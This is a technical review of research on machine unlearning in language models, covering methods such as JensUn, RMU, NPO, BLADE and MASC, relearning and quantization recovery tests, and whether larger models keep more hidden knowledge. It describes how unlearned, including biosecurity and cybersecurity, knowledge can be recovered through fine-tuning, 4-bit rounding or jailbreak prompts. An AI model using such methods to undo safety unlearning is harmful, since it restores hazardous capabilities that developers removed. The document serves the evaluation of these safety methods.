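$$L = \lambda_F\, \mathbb{E}_F\left[\sum_t \text{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x, r_{<t}) \,\|\, \delta_{r_t}\big)\right] + \lambda_R\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[\sum_t \text{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot|x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

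where $r$ is the refusal, repeated or cut to the length of the original answer, and $\delta_{r_t}$ puts all the probability on its next token. The weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ set the balance between forgetting and retention.

The choice of divergence matters most at the start of training. Let $q$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the refusal token. Singh and colleagues prove that the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is

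$$2(1-q) \;\text{ with KL}, \qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \;\text{ with JSD}$$

Before unlearning, $q$ is close to zero. At $q = 0.01$, the KL gradient is 1.98 and the JSD gradient is about 0.05. The retain term has no gradient at this point because the model hasn't yet moved away from the original. So with KL, nothing counteracts the first large updates, and the quality of the model's answers drops and doesn't recover. The JSD gradient peaks at about 0.31, when $q$ is near one third, and then shrinks.

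This explains how JensUn can train for a long time without ruining the model, but not why that training would remove the facts from the weights. The case for removal therefore depends on the recovery tests.

### Few of the held-out facts came back

The researchers wrote 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. One asks how many seconds into its flight Challenger broke apart (73). The answers are names, dates and places, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The researchers counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version of the question, including 15 paraphrases and versions with other questions and answers in the prompt. In one comparison, measured accuracy after RMU was 43 points lower when each question was asked only once than under this stricter test.

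The strict test detected 76% of the facts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before unlearning and none after JensUn. The model's accuracy on related questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, and an automated judge rated its answers to general prompts almost as good as the original model's. After NPO, the test still detected 6% of the facts, accuracy on related questions fell to 44.8%, and the judge usually rated the original model's answers higher.

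The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on either unrelated general knowledge or the retain set. The table shows how many of the forgotten facts each model gave after 400 steps of unlearning and then after relearning:

| Unlearning method | Before relearning | After unrelated facts | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
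| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The same relearning recovered about half of the facts after two of the other methods, so JensUn's figures aren't low because the test was too weak to recover anything. JSD may not be the only reason they are low, though, because the researchers tuned each method separately and JensUn's learning rate was about three times the one they used with KL divergence.

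The length of unlearning also affected how much could be recovered. Before any recovery attempt, a model given 200 steps of JensUn looked almost the same as one given 400, and neither gave any of the forgotten facts. But training the 200-step model on the retain set brought back 23% of them.

In a harder test, similar to Deeb and Roger's, the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten questions from two topics and tested it on the 60 questions from the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a second experiment, they made the model unlearn the 20 Salem questions, then retrained it on some of them. Retraining on 2 questions recovered none of the other 18, retraining on 5 recovered 1 of the other 15, and retraining on 10 recovered 1 of the other 10. Rounding the weights to 8-bit or 4-bit precision recovered nothing, though it had reversed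 unlearning by several earlier methods.

This is good evidence that gradient-based unlearning can make pretrained facts much harder to recover. But a failed recovery attempt only puts a lower bound on what remains, and there are several reasons why a different attempt might find more:

- Singh and colleagues retrained on at most 40 questions, far fewer than Deeb and Roger used, and in the larger test these came from different topics than the test questions.
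- The model had to produce each answer itself, while Deeb and Roger's models only had to recognize the right option.
- Xiang and colleagues reversed another kind of refusal training by changing activations while the model answered. Relearning and rounding don't test for this.

The sample is also small. A result of 9 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 26%.

JensUn was less selective on the harder task of removing knowledge about ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on direct questions about them fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, but accuracy on questions about related knowledge also fell, from 60.8% to 42.4%. Facts about celebrities are probably connected to much more other knowledge than the date of an obscure battle is, which may make them harder to remove without damaging that other knowledge.

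### Lasting forgetting and its costs

Xu and colleagues sort unlearning outcomes by asking two things. Does relearning restore performance on the forget set? And did unlearning also ruin performance on the retain set, in which case they call it catastrophic? Most of their experiments used a forget set of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, often with a long series of deletion requests applied one after another. The table gives an example of each outcome from the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, with accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning:

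| Outcome | Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, limited damage | RMU, low learning rate | 78.9 → 48.9 → 79.8 | 65.5 → 58.6 → 64.6 |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, high learning rate | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Apparently irreversible, limited damage | WAGLE | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |

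In the third row, the forgetting lasted even when the researchers retrained the model on the forget set itself. But this was not useful unlearning, because the model had lost its other abilities too. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 39.6% to zero and stayed there.

The method in the last row comes closest to the goal. WAGLE estimates which weights matter most for the forget set and updates only those weights. The researchers combined it with gradient ascent and a retain term, and forgetting persisted whether they retrained the model on part of the retain set or on unrelated text. They found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B.

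They call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified. The relearning data in these runs never included any of the forget set, and in their main experiments, relearning on a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, a lot of damage for an outcome they class as non-catastrophic. The unlearned model still scored 27.8% on the forget set, so the forgetting was incomplete even before any attempt to recover the knowledge.

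Another run shows how misleading a failed recovery attempt can be. Gradient ascent cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.90% to 0.00%. The researchers then tried to recover it in five ways:

| Recovery attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.03% |
| A jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's refusals) | 0.03% |
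| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 78.21% |

Someone who tried only the first four would have concluded that the model had permanently lost its ability on this material. The amount and type of data also mattered. Unrelated text equal to 10% of the forget set raised accuracy to only 0.02%, but ten times as much raised it to 65.66%.

### Can internal changes predict recovery?

Because no list of attacks is complete, it would help to predict recovery from the model's internals. Xu and colleagues propose a measure of how far unlearning moves a model's activations. For each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, then measure how far the average activation moves within that plane. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the movements in the two directions at layer $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers, the measure is

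$$\text{Mean PCA distance} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2}$$

With gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the distance before relearning averaged about 133 in the runs that never recovered and 10 to 12 in the runs that did. For a fixed model and method, this distance therefore gives some indication of whether relearning will work.

This distance is much less useful for comparing different models or methods. The Yi-6B run that returned to 78.21% had a distance of about 32. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of only 1.26 after NPO at a high learning rate, yet relearning brought its forget-set accuracy back to just 43.6%. After NPO at a lower rate, relearning brought it back to about 80%. So a developer can't treat any particular distance as proof of removal.

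### Moving the behavior into fresh weights

A more drastic option is to discard the old weights, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue for in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. A developer first applies a standard unlearning method to a model, then trains a fresh model to imitate its outputs. Knowledge that remains in the old weights but never shows up in those outputs has no direct route into the fresh model. Kodama and colleagues' results on small networks fit this argument, since the networks trained by distillation almost never regained the lost clause.

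But distillation takes far more computation than a few hundred steps of unlearning, because a fresh model has to learn everything the developer wants to keep. It also can't repair poor unlearning, because the fresh model can learn any of the material that still appears in the first model's answers.

### Repairing a broken model can look like remembering

Much of Yi-6B's rise from 0.00% to 78.21% may come from repairing a broken model rather than from recovering hidden knowledge. Xu and colleagues class the run as catastrophic, meaning the model also stopped working on material it was supposed to keep. A model in that state has to regain its general ability to predict text before a test can detect any memory of the forget set.

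General ability alone could account for a large part of the score. Code and abstracts are full of standard phrases and predictable syntax, so a model that had never seen these documents could still predict much of their text. In the similar gradient-ascent run in the table of outcomes, retraining on the forget set also raised performance on the retain set from 6.2% to 65.0%. The retraining data didn't include the retain set, so part of what the model recovered was a broad ability that unlearning had damaged.

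Retraining a model on the forget set can also teach it the material again. Several relearned models scored higher on the forget set than the original model had, with the best reaching 83.8% compared with the original's 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve a model's internal representations. Extra training on the same documents is a simpler explanation. In either case, the gain above 78.9% can't be recovered knowledge.

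The researchers could separate these effects by damaging a reference model with the same gradient ascent, retraining it on the same data and measuring how high its score rose. Without that comparison, the Yi-6B result shows that the collapse was reversible, but not how much of the particular documents the model retained.

The same objection applies only weakly to Deeb and Roger's main results, because their models had little general damage to repair and the relearning data didn't contain the tested facts.

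### Telling damage from removal

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a way to identify broken models. They compare the effects of unlearning on three kinds of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should still know, and generic text from Wikipedia. For each kind of text $C$, they square the gradient of the loss for each weight and average over the samples. The resulting vector $\hat F(C;\theta)$ shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Their main measure is the percentage change in this vector when unlearning turns weights $\theta$ into $\theta'$:

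$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta) - \hat F(C;\theta') \rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta) \rVert} \times 100\%$$

They use it to sort unlearned models into four classes, checking the conditions in this order:

1. **No-op:** the change is below 1.5% for all three kinds of text.
2. **Globally destructive:** the change for generic text is above 1% and at least three quarters as large as the bigger of the other two changes.
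3. **Partially localized:** the forget set changes more than the adjacent text.
4. **Collateral dominant:** the adjacent text changes at least as much as the forget set.

The researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using the WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and then gave 11 of the resulting models the same modest amount of relearning. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy on the forget set after unlearning, and the percentage points that relearning added:

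| Class | Methods | Fall after unlearning | Regained by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Three methods | Under 1% | Under 1 point |
| Partially localized | RMU | 48% | 27 points |
| Collateral dominant | NPO and three others | 9% to 54% | 6 to 30 points |
| Globally destructive | Gradient ascent and two others | 55% to 59% | 0 to 1 point |

Two opposite failures both show up as little recovery in the last column. The no-op models had lost almost nothing to regain, while brief relearning could not rebuild the globally destructive ones. Gradient ascent would look far more durable than RMU if judged only by resistance to relearning, but it cut accuracy on adjacent subjects by 57%, compared with 28% for RMU, and greatly reduced accuracy on general questions.

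Accuracy seems to have recovered almost completely after RMU. Ataee and Triantafillou report that gradient ascent reduced accuracy to chance. If chance means exactly 25%, a 55% fall implies a starting accuracy of about 56%, and RMU's fall followed by its 27-point gain returns accuracy to about that level.

Broad damage to a model can therefore distort a recovery test either way. The test can exaggerate how much specific knowledge remained if relearning repairs the model, as in Yi-6B, or make general damage look like clean removal if relearning fails to repair it. Reporting accuracy on retained and general material before and after relearning would reveal most cases of both.

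The four classes describe changes in sensitivity, and the researchers say these changes don't show whether knowledge has been removed. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the collateral-dominant methods, changed sensitivity by 17.8% for adjacent text and 7.6% for the forget set, but accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%. A method's class can also vary between models. RMU was partially localized on Llama-3.1-8B and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

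### Remembering an algorithm or working it out again

Even an undamaged model can regain an answer without remembering it. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, and then gave them programming problems that called for those algorithms.

They unlearned each algorithm mainly through reinforcement learning. The model answered questions about the algorithm and earned a reward only if another model judged the answer readable and free of any knowledge of the algorithm. On separate test questions, 90% to 96% of answers revealed nothing about it, depending on the model. The programming problems never appeared in the unlearning data. The model could run code and revise failed attempts. Each solution had to run within a time limit, which ruled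 out many slower approaches.

Without hints, none of the three models ever recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms. The table shows a few results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, including attempts with a general hint or a step-by-step explanation:

| Algorithm and purpose | Answers revealing nothing | Solved, no hint | Solved, general hint | Solved, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of neighboring numbers) | 100% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
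| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 72.1% | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (finding a phrase in a text) | 95.0% | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

Kadane's algorithm is short enough that a capable model might invent it from the problem alone, so the high success rate on it is poor evidence that knowledge of it survived unlearning. With Dijkstra's algorithm, more than a quarter of the test answers still revealed something, so leftover memory is a more likely explanation. Success with a step-by-step hint is little evidence of memory in either case, because the hint supplies the algorithm.

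The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low difficulty ratings on a programming website, but none of the 6 with higher ratings. This is consistent with the models deriving the algorithms afresh instead of remembering them. But simple algorithms probably also appear more often in training data, which could leave stronger memories. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Testing a model pretrained on data without the algorithm could, but Zhao and colleagues consider that too expensive.

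The researchers treat the success rate after unlearning as an upper bound on the ability to invent an algorithm, since any leftover memory can only help. The bound is approximate because unlearning can also damage reasoning. The 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma-4-12B, fell from 82.2% to 53.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems after unlearning the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns tasks to workers at the lowest total cost. This damage may partly explain why it failed to recover the algorithm.

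The nine failures don't prove removal either. In another experiment, the researchers blocked models from writing words associated with an algorithm's name, without changing the weights. Success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. The models still contained everything they had learned but often couldn't use it without the name, and an unlearned model could fail for the same reason.

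Fresh derivation can't explain the historical dates that Deeb and Roger recovered, but it is a plausible explanation for the return of algorithms and other skills that follow from general principles. If such a skill is dangerous, a model that can derive it again is still a risk, even if unlearning removed every trace of the original text.

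## Whether knowledge is easier to recover from larger models

A larger model is usually better at reasoning, so it may regain a forgotten algorithm by deriving it again, whatever unlearning did to its weights. Whether it also keeps more of the original knowledge is a separate matter. The argument that it does combines the research on ordinary forgetting with the research on unlearning:

1. Larger models lose less old knowledge to a given amount of fine-tuning.
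2. Gradient-based unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning.
3. Therefore, unlearning removes less knowledge from larger models.

The first premise has reasonable support, although larger models' advantage is often small and depends on how researchers measure forgetting. The second premise is true by definition. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about accidental damage from fine-tuning, whereas unlearning damages knowledge on purpose.

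### Accidental and deliberate damage

If we ignore curvature, the damage that one step of ordinary fine-tuning does to an old fact is proportional to $-\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the fact's gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ and the new task's gradient. One step of gradient ascent on the fact itself, with step size $\eta$, changes the old loss by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \eta\,\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

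The increase in the old loss from a step of gradient ascent does not depend on $\varphi$, the angle between the old-loss and fine-tuning gradients. Suppose every gradient has length 1, the step size is 0.01, and $\cos\varphi$ is −0.1 in a small model and −0.01 in a large one. A step of ordinary fine-tuning then raises the old loss by 0.001 in the small model and by a tenth as much, 0.0001, in the large one. A step of gradient ascent raises it by 0.01 in both, so the large model is better protected against accidental damage but not against unlearning.

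A larger model could still resist unlearning for another reason. Each step of gradient ascent lowers the score of an answer token by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If a large model has memorized an answer with $p = 0.99$, the first step is only a tenth as large as in a small model with $p = 0.90$. This only delays unlearning, though, because the steps get larger as $p$ falls.

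The delay matters if both models get the same amount of unlearning. But a developer who finds that a model still answers the forbidden questions will probably keep training it or raise the learning rate, so the useful comparison is between models that have stopped answering to the same degree.

What larger models keep after unlearning may also depend on why they forget less in ordinary fine-tuning, and the leading explanations point in different directions:

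- **Less overlap between representations.** A large model might lose a fact more cleanly, because a developer could push harder before the model became useless.
- **Spare capacity.** A large model could learn to suppress an answer without overwriting the weights that store it, which would leave more to recover.
- **Smaller changes to the weights.** If a large model needs only a small change to stop answering, then retraining or rounding the weights might easily undo that change, as retraining often did in Kodama and colleagues' small networks.

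### The same unlearning at two sizes

The clearest sign that larger models resist unlearning comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. They invented 20 people, generated pictures of them, and fine-tuned each model on details such as their jobs, email addresses and medical conditions. They then made both models unlearn 20% of these people, using the same learning rate, number of passes and LoRA rank for both.

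The table shows the percentage of personal details that the models gave correctly after unlearning, when the question named the person:

| Method | Forgotten people, 7B | Forgotten people, 13B | Other people, 7B | Other people, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.1 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 28.6 | 40.7 | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 27.1 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 67.9 |
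| DPO | 42.1 | 44.6 | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 21.8 | 36.1 | 50.5 | 63.0 |

With every method, the larger model still gave more of the details it was supposed to forget. It had learned slightly more to begin with, but not enough to explain the difference. Before unlearning, the smaller model gave 91.5% of the details about all 20 people and the larger model gave 96.4%. Before being trained on these people, they gave 13.3% and 11.3%. By these figures, the smaller model kept about 11% of what it had learned after NPO, and the larger model kept about 29%. The last two percentages are rough because the scores from before unlearning cover more people and more types of question than the scores after it.

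Kwon and colleagues suggest that larger models store information more redundantly, which makes it harder to erase. They did not test this, and their results fit the simpler explanation that the same training changed the larger model less. Except with DPO, the larger model also kept more details about the other people. After NPO, the gap between its scores on details it should have kept and details it should have lost was 27 points, close to the smaller model's 29. Its score on a general test of image understanding fell by 0.3 points, compared with 2.6 for the smaller model. More unlearning might have lowered its forget score to the smaller model's level, with a similar loss of other knowledge.

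The researchers also ranked the correct answer among all answers of the same type in the dataset. A score of 100 means the model rated the correct answer most likely, and 0 means it rated it least likely. After NPO, the smaller model scored 52.2 and the larger one 50.0. Kwon and colleagues take such scores as a warning that NPO may only have masked the information, but random ranking would also average 50. This measure shows no sign that the larger model kept more after NPO, though the larger model scored higher after DPO (62.9 against 54.9).

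A comparison of text-only models points to the same role for training settings. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) applied their own method, also called BLADE, and several others to Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The models had learned TOFU's fictitious authors, and the task was to forget 5% of them. PDU is an earlier method that, like BLADE, tightens or relaxes its protection of the retain set during training. The other methods in the table each used the same fixed settings for both model sizes. Utility is a combined score for knowledge the model should keep.

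| Method | Probability of forgotten answers, 1B | 3B | Utility, 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.003 | 0.140 | 0.008 | 0.481 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.073 | 0.147 | 0.453 | 0.566 |
| NPO | 0.245 | 0.219 | 0.454 | 0.542 |
| RMU | 0.369 | 0.602 | 0.546 | 0.644 |
| PDU | 0.073 | 0.009 | 0.588 | 0.687 |
| BLADE | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.597 | 0.655 |
| Reference model | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.599 | 0.659 |

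Gradient ascent destroyed the smaller model but left the larger one with almost three quarters of its reference model's utility. Under three of the four methods with fixed settings, the larger model gave the answers it was meant to forget a higher probability than the smaller model did. Under PDU and BLADE, the larger model suppressed those answers at least as thoroughly as the smaller one.

So a larger model often changes less under a fixed unlearning recipe, but a different recipe can suppress its answers just as well. The probabilities in the last three rows also show that unlearning can suppress answers too much. PDU and BLADE made the forgotten answers much less likely than they are in a model that never saw the authors.

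### Similar forget scores across a 14-fold range of sizes

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) compared more sizes within one model family. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on all the authors in the TOFU dataset, then made them unlearn 10% of those authors.

They used two unlearning methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO that adjusts for the length of the answer and doesn't need a copy of the original model. Margin self-correction (MASC) is their own method. For each token of a forbidden answer, it compares the model's raw score for that token, $z_y$, with the scores of a set $S$ of its strongest rivals:

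$$m = z_y - \log\sum_{v \in S} e^{z_v}$$

If the margin $m$ is large, the model still strongly prefers the original token, so MASC lowers that token's score and raises its rivals' scores. Once the margin is small enough, MASC leaves the token alone. In the main TOFU experiments, MASC compared each token with ten rivals and counted it as dominant if it had more than 70% of their combined probability. Training stopped when no more than 47.5% of the tokens in a small sample of forbidden answers were dominant. Many of the tokens that were still dominant are probably ordinary phrasing that the model doesn't need to forget.

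Di Gennaro and colleagues measured how much the models' answers overlapped with the correct ones, both for TOFU's original questions (exact recall) and for reworded questions (paraphrased recall). They fitted each score to a power law,

$$s(N) = C N^{a}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Before unlearning, the exponent $a$ was 0.269 for exact recall and 0.111 for paraphrased recall. From the smallest model to the largest, those exponents mean increases of about 103% and 34%.

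Not all of that increase came from better memorization of the authors, because the fits use raw scores and the larger models already scored higher before they had seen TOFU. On the original questions, the overlap was 0.198 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.425 for the 7-billion-parameter one. A model can match some of the words in a correct answer just by writing a sensible sentence about the subject.

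After unlearning, the trend with size mostly disappeared. This table gives the values predicted by the fitted curves, calculated from the published constants:

| Measure after unlearning | MASC, 0.5B | MASC, 7B | SimNPO, 0.5B | SimNPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Paraphrased recall | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Utility on retained knowledge | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

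The recall scores went up and down between sizes, so their curves are only a rough summary. Utility followed its curve closely. The larger models had memorized more but ended up with about the same recall as the smaller ones, which at first seems to go against the idea that larger models resist unlearning.

MASC's stopping rule may explain some of the similarity, because MASC trains each model until it reaches a threshold instead of for a fixed number of steps. But SimNPO has no such rule, and its results were just as flat across model sizes.

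Whether the larger models had anything left to recover depends on what a model of each size would score without ever having learned the forgotten authors. Comparing the unlearned models with the same models before any TOFU training overstates how much the smallest one kept, because training on the other authors also teaches a model how TOFU's answers are usually worded. In that comparison, it looks as if the smallest model kept a lot (0.39 after unlearning, 0.20 before any TOFU training) and the largest kept nothing (0.41 and 0.43).

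The reference models that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used had learned that wording from the other 90% of the authors. The models' overlap with the forbidden answers was 0.379 at 1 billion parameters and 0.382 at 3 billion. These are Llama models, so the figures may not hold for Qwen. If they do, every unlearned Qwen model scored close to a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, and the test could reveal little about how much hidden knowledge was left at any size.

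Di Gennaro and colleagues did not report a relearning test. They checked for hidden knowledge by rounding the weights of 7-billion-parameter models to 4 bits and testing them on a separate benchmark, MUSE. One part of MUSE measures how much text from the Harry Potter books a model can reproduce word for word. The original model scored 99.7 out of 100. After SimNPO it scored zero, but rounding its weights raised the score to 71.3. After MASC it scored 0.9, and rounding did not change the score.

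This result is a strong reason to interpret the flat recall scores cautiously. SimNPO was one of the two methods in the size comparison, and a model from which it had apparently removed the Harry Potter text still contained most of that text. Models of different sizes could have the same recall score after SimNPO but contain very different amounts of hidden knowledge.

### A relearning test at 1 and 3 billion parameters

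Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did run a relearning test at two sizes. BLADE trains a model to be uncertain about each token of a forbidden answer, up to a limit. With $H(p_t)$ for the entropy of the model's prediction at token $t$, $V$ for the number of tokens in its vocabulary and $N$ now for the number of tokens in the answer, the forget loss is

$$L_F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; \tau\log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

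Entropy is highest, at $\log V$, when the model assigns every token the same probability. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.7, so a token stops affecting the loss once its entropy reaches 70% of the maximum. Before each unlearning step, BLADE also takes three ordinary training steps on the retain set to repair earlier damage.

After unlearning, one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set lowered a composite score by an average of 69% for BLADE and 61% for PDU, across both model sizes and three sizes of forget set. The score combines utility with low probability of, and low overlap with, the forbidden answers. BLADE's average had been about 0.82, so a 69% fall takes it to about 0.25. If utility stayed near 0.6, a score of 0.25 would correspond to a probability and an overlap of about 0.8 for answers that the model had almost never given after unlearning.

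This suggests that much of the knowledge was still there, since one pass over new facts usually teaches a model much less than that. But the results can't show an effect of size, because the averages combine the two models. Separate figures for each model wouldn't settle the question either, because the researchers retrained the models on the test questions and didn't give their reference models the same training. If the larger model had recovered more, it might only have learned the answers faster. The researchers also used a single random seed.

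The authors think that BLADE is vulnerable because it changes the model only just enough to suppress the answers. If a larger model needs a smaller change to reach the same level of uncertainty, stopping there will leave more of that model's original structure intact. Continuing past that point, as Singh and colleagues did with longer runs of JensUn, could remove this difference between larger and smaller models.

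BLADE's use of LoRA is another reason to expect recovery, because switching off the adapters restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as a benefit, because a developer can easily reverse a mistake. It also means the old knowledge is certainly still in the frozen weights, and the adapters only counteract it. MASC's main experiments and all the unlearning by Kwon and colleagues used LoRA too. Hu and colleagues found that knowledge is easier to recover after unlearning with LoRA than after updating all the weights, so these comparisons may not apply to full fine-tuning.

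The largest model in these comparisons has 13 billion parameters. Ataee and Triantafillou included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in their sensitivity measurements, but those measurements don't show how much knowledge someone could recover.

### Measuring recovery against a reference model

Comparing recovery across sizes requires a score that allows for what each model could do without the forgotten knowledge. One such score is the recovery fraction:

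$$R = \frac{s_{\text{relearned}} - s_{\text{reference}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{reference}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{relearned}}$ is the unlearned model's score after relearning, $s_{\text{original}}$ is the score of the model before unlearning, and $s_{\text{reference}}$ is the score of a reference model of the same size that lacks the knowledge. The original and reference models should get the same relearning run as the unlearned one. If $R$ is 0, the unlearned model scores the same after relearning as the reference model. If $R$ is 1, relearning has recovered all of the knowledge.

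Suppose that a small and a large model get these invented scores:

| Model | Original | Relearned | Reference | $R$ | Relearned ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 45 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Large | 80 | 70 | 45 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The small model recovers 15 of the 30 points that depended on the forgotten knowledge, and the large one recovers 25 of 35. If we ignored the reference models and divided each relearned score by the original score, both models would seem to have recovered at least three quarters of their knowledge, and the gap between the fractions they recovered would shrink from 0.21 to about 0.13.

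Each model size also needs its own reference model. If we used the small model's reference score of 30 for the large model, the large model's $R$ would be 0.80 instead of 0.71, because some of what it can guess or learn quickly would count as recovered knowledge.

Changing the reference score can reverse the result. If the large model's reference score were 65 instead of 45, its $R$ would be 5/15, or 0.33, a smaller share than the small model's. The simple ratio would still be 0.88.

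$R$ becomes unreliable when the original score is close to the reference score, because a small error in either one changes the fraction a lot. This can easily happen when a model never learned the facts well. Kwon and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on two earlier benchmarks of invented people had learned few of the personal details that unlearning was later supposed to remove, so a low score after unlearning is little evidence that unlearning removed them.

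Estimating $R$ precisely takes many test questions, even when the facts were well learned. If each score in the example were a percentage of 400 questions, the size of TOFU's largest standard forget set, the standard error of the 0.21 difference would be about 0.13, so chance alone could plausibly produce the difference. This calculation treats the scores as independent, and comparing the models question by question might reduce the error. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.08, and the difference would be fairly convincing.

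### An experiment that could decide the matter

The existing comparisons each lack something. Kwon and colleagues did not suppress the answers equally at both sizes, Di Gennaro and colleagues had similar suppression but no relearning test, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did not put their reference models through relearning. A decisive experiment would combine all of these in one model family, with at least four sizes and preferably some above 30 billion parameters:

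1. **Teach every model the same invented facts.** The facts should be independent of one another and appear many times and in many wordings, mixed into further pretraining on ordinary text. This would make them more like pretrained facts, which Deeb and Roger found much easier to recover than birthdays taught in a short fine-tuning run.
2. **Make a reference model at each size.** It should get the same training, with the forget set left out.
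3. **Suppress the answers equally.** At each size, the researchers should tune the unlearning settings and stop when the model scores the same as its reference model on the forget set. They should also set a limit on damage to the retain set, and update all the weights.
4. **Retrain on half of the forget set and test on the other half.** The original and reference models should get the same training. The researchers should tune the learning rate at each size and record scores throughout the run, not just at one step.
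5. **Calculate $R$ at each size.** This should include several random seeds and at least two kinds of unlearning, such as NPO and JensUn, because the effect of size may depend on the method.

If $R$ rose with size for every method, that would be good evidence that unlearning leaves more recoverable knowledge in larger models. If it rose for NPO but not for JensUn, the more likely cause would be that some methods stop too early in larger models. A flat or falling $R$ would count against the claim, even if larger models needed more steps to suppress the answers.

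To test the argument from ordinary forgetting directly, the researchers could also fine-tune copies of the same models on an unrelated task and measure how many of the invented facts each model forgot at equal performance on that task. If the larger models forgot fewer facts during fine-tuning but had the same $R$ as the smaller ones after unlearning, their resistance to accidental damage would not carry over to deliberate damage. If both advantages increased with model size, the researchers could then look for a shared cause, for example by comparing two models of the same size with different amounts of spare capacity.
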